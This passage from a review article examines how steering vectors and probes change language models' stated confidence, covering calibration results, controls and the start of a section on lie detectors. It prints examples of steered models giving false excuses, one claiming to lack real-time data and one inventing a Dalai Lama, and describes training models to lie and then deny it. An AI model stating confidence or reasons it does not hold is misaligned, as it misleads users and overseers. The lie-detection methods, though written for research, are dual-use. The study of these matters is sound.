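| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the reduction, so most of it came from disturbing flagged answers, not from expressing doubt. The real direction raised the correlation there only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63. On the other two sets, random vectors achieved 36% and 40% of the reduction, and the real direction raised the correlation much more than they did.

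Sampling ten answers is slow, so Ji and colleagues also tried predicting both uncertainties with probes. Confident wrong answers then fell only to 22.3% on TriviaQA and 29.7% on PopQA, which is worse than random vectors did with sampled entropy. Yet the correlation on TriviaQA rose to 0.86, compared with 0.63 with sampling. If they computed that correlation against the probe's predictions, the uncertainty the model expressed closely matched those predictions while its confident errors hardly changed.

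One case shows how the method can make a model less honest. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama correctly named Auroras Encore in every sampled reply that Ji and colleagues print. The replies differed on details such as the jockey and the finishing time, so the semantic entropy was 1.83 out of a possible 2.30. After steering, the model wrote that it lacked "real-time data access" and couldn't name the winner. It withheld an answer it had given consistently, and its excuse was false, since a race from 2013 needs no live data. The change still improves the correlation and disagreement scores, because high entropy now goes with high stated uncertainty.

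The method can also miss real doubt. The model was asked what chemists were trying to make when they discovered the dye mauveine. Its main answer was "Quinoline", but all ten sampled answers were quinine. The entropy was 0, so the formula adds no doubt to the main answer, even though none of the samples supported it.

When the model makes a consistent mistake, however, the method keeps it honest. Asked for a third divided by a half, Llama computed 3 divided by 0.5 and answered 6, again with an entropy of 0, so the formula adds no hedging. A method designed for accuracy would try to lower the model's confidence in that answer.

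### A probe for accuracy and a separate rating

Miao and Ungar aim for accuracy. They prompted each model to solve a problem, to rate its confidence without solving it, or to do both. Each model tried each problem 50 times under the solve-only prompt. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct solutions from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A second regression predicts the rating the model gives under the rating-only prompt.

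In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on test questions, and the rating probe explained up to 85%. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likelihood of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

Miao and Ungar have stronger evidence than the low cosine, which proves little by itself. They found ten directions in the activations that predict accuracy and ten that predict the rating. Deleting the rating directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96% of its explanatory power, and deleting the accuracy directions left the rating probe with 96–99%. Deleting a probe's own ten directions removed almost all of its explanatory power.

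The two signals are still related. The best-matched combinations from the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions by subtracting averages, the usual method in steering, the cosine between them reached +0.26 under the rating-only prompt. Under the prompt that asked the model to solve and rate, it fell as low as −0.63, so the direction for sounding sure pointed partly away from the direction for being right.

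Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for engagement with it. This explanation is doubtful because the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they say they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal could come from the expectation of having to solve the problem, or from the different wording.

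Steering under the combined prompt also made the model's solutions worse, so their calibration method uses separate runs. It has two stages:

1. The probe reads the activation at the end of the solving prompt and predicts the model's accuracy on question *q*. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down, adjusts the prediction to give a target $c_q$.
2. On other questions, the researchers vary the steering strength from −2 to 2 and record the average rating *f*(α) at each step. They then read this curve backwards to find the strength for the target:

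$$\alpha_q = f^{-1}(c_q)$$

For example, Llama's average rating on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 45.3 without steering and 18.2 at a strength of −0.75. For a problem with a target of about 18, the program would therefore apply a strength near −0.75 while the model writes its rating.

The model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run, so steering the rating can't damage the solution. But the rating then describes the problem rather than the particular solution. If the model solves a problem correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, both solutions get the same target. Steering also leaves the solution's wording unchanged, so a reader could see an unhedged "The answer is 12" next to a rating of 30.

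On MATH, Mistral's ECE fell from 35.1% to 3.3%. The table also gives the squared error, which Miao and Ungar call the Brier score. They compare each average rating with the share of 50 solutions that were correct, so their scores are much lower than ordinary Brier scores would be. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | ECE (%) | Squared error (×100) | Least error after an equal shift (×100) |
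|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 8.4 → 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 15.9 → 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 16.7 → 3.5 | 3.7 |

The last column shows how far one could get by moving every unsteered rating by the same amount. With *d* the rating minus the accuracy on a question, an equal shift can remove the average of *d* but not its spread. The average of *d* is never larger than the ECE, so

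$$\text{error after shift} \;\ge\; \overline{d^2} - \bar{d}^{\,2} \;\ge\; \text{squared error} - \text{ECE}^2$$

Llama's steered ratings do far better than any equal shift could, and Mistral's do clearly better. This suggests that the probe added information about individual questions. For Qwen, the advantage is slight. An AUROC or the score of a constant rating would make the comparison more conclusive, but Miao and Ungar report neither.

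Each steered rating in the table is also an average of 50 samples. A user would normally see only one sample, which could be much further from the target.

### Turning "yes" into "no"

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model answer first, then steered its stated confidence in that answer. Qwen3-4B solved maths problems and filled in a form with its reasoning, its answer and whether it was confident, "yes" or "no". It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

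They trained probes on the tokens between the answer and the verdict to predict whether an answer marked "yes" was wrong. When the probe's output *p* is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers:

$$z'_h = \big(1 + (g_h - 1)\,s\big)\, z_h, \qquad s = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head *h*, and $g_h$ is a number learned for that head, where 1 means no change. Rescaling a head's output is the same as adding a multiple of that output, so this is steering with a computed vector. Training adjusted the $g_h$ to make "yes" less likely on wrong answers, with a penalty if a right answer lost more than 30% of its original margin in favor of "yes".

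All values in the table are percentages. The plain steering baseline adds a fixed vector without using the probe.

| Model and method | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers, "yes" to "no" | Right answers, "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no steering | 21.9 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, plain steering | 21.9 | 66.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe-conditioned, last token | 11.7 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 10.8 |
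| Qwen3-4B, probe-conditioned, five earlier tokens | 9.2 | 91.1 | 63.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, no steering | 26.3 | 76.8 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B, probe-conditioned, last token | 16.9 | 81.7 | 52.5 | 11.6 |

Unlike Zhao and colleagues' uniform steering, this method greatly improves how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, at least in Qwen. But right answers are more common than wrong ones, so a 10.8% loss among them affects many reports. Qwen almost always says "yes", so its calibration error implies an accuracy of roughly 75%. At that accuracy, about 30% of the new "no" verdicts at the last token are for correct answers. If the model was sure of those answers, steering turned honest reports into false ones.

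The plain steering baseline failed almost completely, but it was weak. Li and colleagues built its vector by comparing wrong answers marked "yes" with wrong answers marked "no", and the model rarely wrote "no". They scaled the vector to a length between 1 and 8 and added it at one layer and one token. Ji and colleagues found that vectors of length 1 have less effect in Qwen2.5, because its activations are long, and Miao and Ungar tried vectors up to twice the average length of an activation. The baseline therefore shows only that weak steering had almost no effect. Stronger steering might have changed the verdicts, but without the probe it could not have selectively left those on right answers unchanged.

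### The case for a readout failure

Miao and Ungar argue that models are overconfident because of a "readout failure," in which the model contains the information it needs but the process that writes the rating doesn't use it. If they are right, an unsteered model that rates everything 90 is already misreporting, and steering corrects the report.

A linear probe can estimate how often a model will succeed before the model has written anything, even when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. A different direction in the activations controls the model's confidence rating, and steering along it raises or lowers the rating fairly smoothly. Connecting the two takes one number per question and no retraining, and it removes most of the calibration error. Control over the rating alone couldn't have produced Llama's improvement on individual questions, so the activations must also contain information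 about which problems the model can solve.

The mechanism also seems to persist after chat training. Vectors made from base models work in the chat versions, which are usually more overconfident. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from the base model lowered the average confidence rating from 87.8 to 11.4. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that chat training distorts the confidence a model reports without destroying the internal estimate behind it.

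Research on other tasks has found similar results. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a model's stated confidence was almost constant, while an internal measure detected errors in the same predictions with an AUROC more than 0.4 higher. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) finds that probes can detect when a model is working from a corrupted intermediate result, while its stated confidence depends only on whether the final output looks plausible. Guo and colleagues improved ratings through training that mostly changed how the model converts its internal state into a number.

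On this view, steering resembles correcting a person who says "definitely" out of habit. The model's rating hardly varied before steering, and now it varies with something inside the model that tracks how likely the model is to succeed. It matters little that the correction comes from outside the model, since training does too. If the probe measures what the model believes, this argument succeeds, and steering each statement separately can make a model both better calibrated and more honest.

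### Belief or chance of being right?

However, the probe's target is how often the model is right, not how often it gives the same answer. The two differ when a model keeps making the same mistake, as these invented cases show.

| Fifty answers to one question | Share correct | Share giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 45 correct, 5 different wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 45 with the same wrong answer, 5 correct | 0.10 | 0.90 |
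| 50 different wrong answers | 0 | 0.02 |

In the second case, Miao and Ungar's method would aim for a rating of 10, although the model gives the same answer nine times out of ten. Ji and colleagues' formula would add little doubt, because the entropy is low. Li and colleagues' method targets such cases, because its probe learns to pick out wrong answers that the model marked as confident. Ji and colleagues' method also depends partly on correctness, not only on belief, because they trained the detector that triggers it on whether answers were wrong.

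A correctness probe may also be detecting how hard the question is, which any capable model could estimate. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and, like Miao and Ungar, read activations at the end of the question. On full test sets, a model's own activations generally predicted its correctness no better than another model's did.

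Much of this is because the models tend to fail on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that predicts Llama's errors will usually predict Qwen's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on maths, including the MATH dataset. Miao and Ungar report their calibration results only on MATH, so their probe may be steering ratings towards an estimate of difficulty that another model could have supplied.

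*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with larger models. After training on questions and responses, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct.

These results don't refute the readout view, because Ashuach and colleagues tested whether models have private information about their own correctness, not whether they have an estimate of it. People also judge their chances on a maths problem by how hard it looks, and that judgement is still a belief about themselves even if someone else could reach it from the same evidence.

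Whether the model uses the estimate matters more. Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if the model uses it. This is a problem for the readout argument, in which the process that writes the rating does not use the accuracy signal. If nothing else in the model uses the signal either, researchers can extract it, but calling it the model's belief seems wrong. Defenders of the readout view could answer that the model uses the signal elsewhere, for example to adjust how carefully it works, and fails to use it only when giving a rating.

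Miao and Ungar didn't test this. They steered along the rating direction but not the accuracy direction. A direct test would be to steer along the accuracy direction and see whether the model checks its work more or declines more problems.

The available evidence is unfavorable, though it comes from another model and task. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B's activations before it answered separated right from wrong answers only modestly (an AUROC of 0.59). After the researchers controlled for stated confidence and token probability, the remaining correctness signal was no better than chance at predicting whether the model would abstain (0.51). The model's decisions seemed to depend on its confidence, with no sign of further knowledge of whether it was right.

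### When the estimate is wrong

A steered rating inherits the probe's errors. Let *b* be the model's internal confidence, $s_0$ its unsteered rating and *p* the probe's estimate, and suppose steering works perfectly, so that the new rating equals *p*. The rating then moves closer to the model's belief only if

$$|p - b| < |s_0 - b|$$

Suppose a model names the same capital city in every run (*b* = 1) and rates its confidence at 80 out of 100. A probe trained only on maths problems gives an estimate of 0.35. Steering towards that estimate lowers the rating to 35, so the gap between the rating and *b* grows from 0.20 to 0.65. A reader can't tell from the output that the probe has failed.

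Miao and Ungar tested their steering vector on other datasets but report no calibration results for them. Their figures also suggest that the same steering strength can produce ratings about twice as high on one dataset as on another, which would be a problem even with a perfect probe. A strength of −0.75 lowered Qwen's average rating to 29.3 on MATH, but the same strength lowered it only to 58.3 on MMLU, using a vector built from MATH.

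Li and colleagues show that steering with a weak probe can make a model's confidence misleading even on familiar data. At one of the tokens between the answer and the verdict, their probe separated right and wrong answers less well than at neighboring tokens. Steering Qwen there lowered the AUROC from 66.5% to 38.2%, so higher confidence now tended to go with wrong answers. The ECE rose only from 21.9% to 22.7% and almost no "yes" verdicts changed, so a developer who monitored only those two measures would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

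Matching a model's words to an internal estimate also removes a way of catching the estimate's errors. Ji and colleagues found that stated and semantic uncertainty together detected wrong answers better than semantic uncertainty alone, in all nine combinations of model and question set. For Qwen on PopQA, adding stated uncertainty raised the AUROC from 53% to 75%. Without steering, stated uncertainty evidently carried information that semantic uncertainty lacked. If steering made the two agree perfectly, that information would be lost.

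### Is it still the model's own report?

Even when the estimate is right, a process outside the model links it to the statement. In Miao and Ungar's method, a probe reads an activation, a fitted curve converts the result into a steering strength, and a program adds the vector at that strength. The model itself only produces the activation and writes the number.

That alone doesn't make the report someone else's. A brain implant that turns attempted speech into sound also uses an outside decoder, but we would still call the words the patient's own because the decoder picks up what the patient was trying to say. We wouldn't if the device instead measured the patient's pulse and announced "I feel calm". A probe trained on correctness could be like either device, and the ECE doesn't show which.

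A useful test would be whether the steered model treats the rating as its own, for instance by standing by high ratings and checking answers with low ones. The model can't do this in Miao and Ungar's set-up, because the run that produces the rating contains no solution. In Li and colleagues' method, the verdict follows the finished answer, and the reasoning before it stays unchanged. A model can argue firmly for an answer and then write that it isn't confident, without having found any flaw in the argument.

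As with Platt scaling, an operator can keep the correction separate from the model's report. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct and uses the classifier's probability directly as the confidence score. Li and colleagues don't report how well their probe does alone on the test problems, so it is unclear whether passing its estimate through the model adds any accuracy.

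Steering has a practical advantage, because readers who would ignore a separate score will still see a hedge in the text. But a steered "I am 30% sure" is honest only if the model's own confidence is also about 30%, and neither Miao and Ungar nor Li and colleagues compared their steered reports with a separate measure of that confidence.

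## What else changes when confidence is steered

Steering can change a model's answers or internal confidence as well as its stated confidence, and any of these changes can improve the calibration score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, with stated and internal confidence both at 90% on every question. The table shows three ways to remove its calibration error.

| What steering changes | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Share correct | ECE |
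|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0.9 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Only the wording | 60% | 0.9 | 60% | 0 |
| Wording and internal confidence | 60% | 0.6 | 60% | 0 |
| Answers (the model declines 33 it would have got wrong) | 90% | 0.9 | 90% | about 0 |

Steering makes the model less honest only when it changes just the wording, because that opens a gap of 0.3 between stated and internal confidence. It can also improve the calibration score by making answers worse. For example, a model that states 60% confidence and is right 80% of the time becomes perfectly calibrated if steering makes a quarter of its right answers wrong.

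Steering has had side effects in three studies. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same run, its solutions got worse. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering changed how often a model abstained, and in Yang and Jia's study, it changed which answers a model took back.

### More wrong answers behind a calibration effect

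Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tried to improve when a model refuses to answer. Ideally, it would answer questions about people and things it knows and decline the rest. The method removes parts of the activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has identified. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* from a few directions out of a very large set:

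$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $f_j$ is how active it is. Training keeps most $f_j$ at zero. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognizable thing. Removing a feature means subtracting $f_j d_j$ from the activation, so it is a form of steering with a computed vector.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found features that are active almost only on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active almost only on names it can't. Strengthening a "known" feature made the model more likely to make up an answer about an invented athlete.

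Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. It separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, about as well as a linear probe (0.887, with overlapping error ranges). Steering with the single best feature did not change when the model refused. Removing 200 features, 0.3% of the full set, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of removing random sets of 200.

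That no longer looked like strong evidence for a calibration mechanism after Vicentino had Claude mark the answers. The last row of the table is 100% minus the other two.

| Questions about known entities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 62% | 77% |
| Correct answers | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

If the last row is mostly refusals, the model refused less often on entities it knew. A score that counts only refusals would improve, although the model gave no correct answers afterwards. Vicentino calls the effect "induced confabulation" and concludes that beating random feature sets is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a calibration mechanism. The comparison with random sets showed that removing just any 200 features wouldn't have the same effect, but it couldn't show whether removing these 200 improved calibration or made the model invent more answers.

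The starting rate of 8% is low for entities labeled as known. The model may have recognized the names without knowing the facts in question, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts the model knows well. The rise in wrong answers is still a serious problem for a method meant to improve calibration.

### One feature at a time

In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, an ICML paper, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) removed 300 SAE features one at a time and measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. ECE changed by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 128 most helpful features together worsened calibration, raising ECE by 0.14 points, and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many dimensions rather than concentrated in a few features.

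Vicentino's result for a single feature agrees with this, but a null result can have other causes. If several features carry the same information, removing one makes little difference because the others still carry it. The features may also be poor. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. On real activations, SAEs with partly random features matched fully trained ones at causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Small effects from SAE features are therefore weak evidence about how the model stores knowledge.

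CORAL itself doesn't use SAE features. A small neural network reads the activations for each answer option and predicts $r_j$, the correct target (1 or 0) minus the probability $p_j$ the model gives that option. The method centers these predictions so that they add up to zero and then corrects the probabilities:

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\, \tilde r_j,\, 0)}{\sum_k \max(p_k + \gamma\, \tilde r_k,\, 0)}$$

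Here $\tilde r_j$ is the centered prediction and γ sets the strength. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but the formula leaves the model's activations unchanged. It can still change which option has the highest probability.

For Mistral-7B on RACE, a reading test, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, while ECE barely changed (from 3.2% to 3.1%). On MMLU, accuracy rose by about three points and ECE fell from 18.5% to 3.3%. But when the correction changes an answer, the model no longer reports the one it originally found most probable. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the model is then more truthful but not honest, unless the network's prediction counts as part of what the model believes.

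### When the probe moves and the answers don't

In Vicentino's experiment, the answers got worse. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, report a large internal change that had no effect on the answers. They matched 423 maths problems that a model had solved with 423 it hadn't, by topic and approximate length. A probe on the last token of the problem predicted success with 70–75% accuracy. They call the probe's output the model's "solvability belief".

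To change this belief, they added the probe's weight vector to the activation at that token on problems where the probe predicted failure.

| Problems | Probe output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% |
| Coding | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% |
| Planning | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% |

Steering solved problems towards "unsolvable" also left accuracy unchanged. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the belief is a passive observer of the model's reasoning.

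But the jump in the probe's output doesn't show that a belief changed. With *w* the probe's weights,

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) = w \cdot h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A large enough α will push the probe's output close to 1 whether or not the rest of the model responds to *w*. The experiment may therefore have changed only the probe's output. Or it may have changed a belief without affecting accuracy, because expecting to solve a problem doesn't provide a way to solve it. Asking the steered model how likely it was to succeed would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

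Sanyal and colleagues explain the null result by geometry. The model's activations vary along roughly 34 to 44 effective dimensions before it starts writing, but along only 16 to 18 during its reasoning. They argue that a small change to the activations before writing therefore can't redirect the reasoning. This claim seems too strong, since Yang and Jia changed what a model wrote next by steering at a single token.

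### The best probe is often a weak lever

A simpler explanation is that a probe's weights are often a poor steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference between two averages:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Δμ is the usual steering vector, the difference between the average activations of two classes. Σ describes how much activations vary within a class, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class differ widely, which makes it a better detector. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ.

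A vector can also look effective just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect *K*, the average change in the model's next-token predictions on a set *N* of unrelated sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{unsteered}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

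The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six cases, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with Δμ. The probe had a low cosine similarity with Δμ, so a large part of its steering vector lay in dimensions that had little effect on the answer.

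The size of this difference depends on the prompts. When the probe and the steering used the same text format, a direction close to Gemma's best probe steered truthfulness 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ, mainly because Δμ had become much weaker. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test solvability or stated confidence, but their results make Sanyal and colleagues' null result less informative, since a vector made from probe weights may fail to steer the model even when the model uses the property the probe detects.

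### Confidence and double-checking

Accuracy is also only a rough measure of whether a belief matters. In a reasoning model, another measure is how long the model keeps checking an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. The models proposed only one distinct answer in about 87% of runs, but made about eight proposals per run on average across all runs.

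After the model proposed an answer, the researchers added a sentence that made it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They built a steering vector by subtracting activations in low-rated cases from those in high-rated cases, then applied it just after the model proposed an answer, without asking for a rating. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that a word like "Wait" or "Hmm" came next by 0.36, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22.

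Continuous steering towards high confidence also shortened the rest of the reasoning, removing about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average across the models. Steering towards low confidence added nearly five proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little, which is plausible if most of the extra checking only repeats the same answer.

Steering with a vector built from confidence ratings can also change what a model does about its answer. A model steered to sound more confident may check its answer less, even though it has no new information about it. This fits the view in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that ratings reflect readiness to commit.

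Steering can change how much a model checks its work without changing its confidence ratings much. Cheng and colleagues built another vector by contrasting final proposals with earlier ones. It controlled checking about as well as the confidence vector, but Olmo's ratings differed by only 1.1 points between its two directions, compared with 4.7 for the confidence vector. Without steering, ratings and stopping were only weakly correlated (0.15, when the imbalance between final and earlier proposals allows at most 0.59). Confidence seems to be one of several influences on when a model stops.

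### Which answers give way

If steering makes a model withhold answers, it matters which ones. Sadeghi and Becker sampled five extra answers to each of 4,000 PopQA questions. They called an error confident if at least four of the five samples repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did and none of the answers was correct. They then steered the models along one vector towards "unknown" on every question. The table shows how much more often the models abstained, in percentage points.

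| Answer before steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain error, random vector | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |

This is good news for honesty because the models mostly withheld answers that they would not have repeated. They kept the answers they gave consistently, including the wrong ones. The vector contained no information about individual questions, so this selectivity must come from the model. Stronger random vectors also turned far more uncertain errors than confident errors into abstentions. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering in any direction turns uncertain answers into abstentions, and that the real vector produces more abstentions at the same level of side effects.

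Steering rarely recovered a correct answer. Among errors where at least one sample had been right, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models. A random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these gains probably come from disturbing answers that were nearly tied.

### Steering towards ambiguity

Most of these vectors target confidence, truth or knowledge. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) targeted a different cause of doubt, questions with more than one meaning. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other", and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

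The main measure of confidence was the probability the model gave its answer, so here steering acts on internal confidence. The gains were small and sporadic. In Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous open questions, smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.543 to 0.458. But answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answers (F1), also fell, from 0.554 to 0.504. On the two multiple-choice sets, the same model's stated confidence remained about as well calibrated as before. Steering can therefore change internal confidence without a matching change in the confidence the model states.

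Nikas and colleagues compared the ambiguity vector with a sentiment vector and 20 random directions. The sentiment vector had almost no effect. The ambiguity vector beat most of the random directions in some settings, but not consistently across question sets and ways of measuring confidence. They also applied standard corrections, such as Platt scaling, to the confidence scores with and without steering. After correction, steered confidence did better than unsteered confidence in only one of the seven models, on a score that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions.

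In one printed example, the vector lowered the model's confidence for a bad reason. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, the unsteered model answered 1935 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. With the ambiguity vector, the steered model made up a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965, still answered 1935, and lowered its rating to 4. Nikas and colleagues present this as greater sensitivity to ambiguity and do not judge the quality of the text. But the reason the model gave for the lower rating was false, much like the explanation that Ji and colleagues' steered model gave about the Grand National.

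In the same study, the ambiguity directions were more useful in training. Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned the model while discouraging changes to its activations outside those directions. Calibration error on AmbigQA fell to 0.090, compared with 0.127 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.136 when they used random directions instead. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself.

### When the intended direction deserves the credit

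Random directions are an easy control to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Comparing against one mostly tests whether a push in an unrelated direction would do the same. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of control for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users. All directions had nearly the same side effect on unrelated text. The real vector's effect was 4.23.

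| Control (320 directions each) | 95th percentile of effect | Stronger than the real vector | Typical cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | ±0.01 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | ±0.34 |
| Same example pairs, signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | ±0.58 |

The last kind uses the same activation differences $d_i$ as the real vector but flips about half of them:

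$$v_{\text{flipped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i d_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \pm 1$$

This should remove what the pairs have in common, but it often doesn't. A quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8. The real vector failed this comparison at the threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance, partly because some of the controls were near-copies of it. They recommend reporting the cosines with the result so that readers can see how different the controls were.

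Other tests of steering are more favorable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with control directions that were matched for length, matched for side effects, or built from shuffled labels. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero. But an effect can be specific to the vector in one model and not in another. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for a chosen task had an effect of 0.82 in Llama, while the controls reached at most 0.09. In Qwen, the vector had an effect of 0.54, and three control vectors had slightly larger effects (0.61 to 0.67). A random direction had an effect of only 0.18 in Qwen, so a study that used no other control would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task vector.

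A vector can also push towards a symbol instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured a standardized effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels and 0.00 after reversing them. A confidence vector could have the same flaw if every high-confidence example ended in a large number. Cheng and colleagues partly address this by testing their vector on other scales, including "low", "medium" and "high". A stricter test would reverse the scale, so that 0 means certain and 9 means a guess. If steering towards confidence still produces high numbers, the vector is promoting those numbers rather than confidence.

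Researchers can attribute a shift in stated confidence to the intended direction if the shift is larger than the one related vectors with the same side effect produce in the same model, and if it reverses when the steering scale changes sign. They also have to mark the answers before and after steering, because Vicentino's features outperformed their random controls while making the model wrong more often. Neither check shows whether internal confidence also changed, and the probe that supplied the steering vector can't be used to test that.

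## Lie detectors and steering towards honesty

A lie detector built for another purpose could check a steered model more independently than the probe used to create the steering vector. But most lie detectors are designed to detect statements the model believes are false, so they may miss a steered model that believes what it states but misstates how sure it is.

### How lie detectors work

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The paper compares four detectors, each looking for a different sign of lying.

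Researchers train an *instruction-pair probe* to identify, from a model's activations, whether a factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or one to be deceptive. They use the same statement with both instructions and leave out its end, so the probe can learn how an instruction to deceive changes the activations, but not whether a statement is true. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the text stops at "The blue whale is the", before the word that would make the sentence true or false. To score a new reply, a program averages the probe's output over the tokens.

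*Follow-up detectors* use the model's response to questions posed after its reply. To train their "Did you lie?" probe, Cooney and colleagues had models answer questions about which country a city is in. Some prompts told the model to be honest, some told it to lie and then confess, and some told it to lie and then deny it. The probe uses the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied. Because the training data include lies that the model then denied, the answer alone isn't enough to tell whether it lied. A similar detector uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and measures only how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each. It works if having just lied changes how a model answers other questions.

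The fourth detector in the comparison is a judge model that reads the reply and any written reasoning before it. Truth probes can also serve as lie detectors, with a program raising a flag whenever the model asserts something the probe scores as false.

All of these methods need a cut-off above which a reply counts as a lie. For the probes and the unrelated questions, Cooney and colleagues set it so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The cut-off can greatly change the result. An earlier paper reported that an instruction-pair probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a mistake in the code that set the cut-off. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

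### Models whose beliefs were checked first

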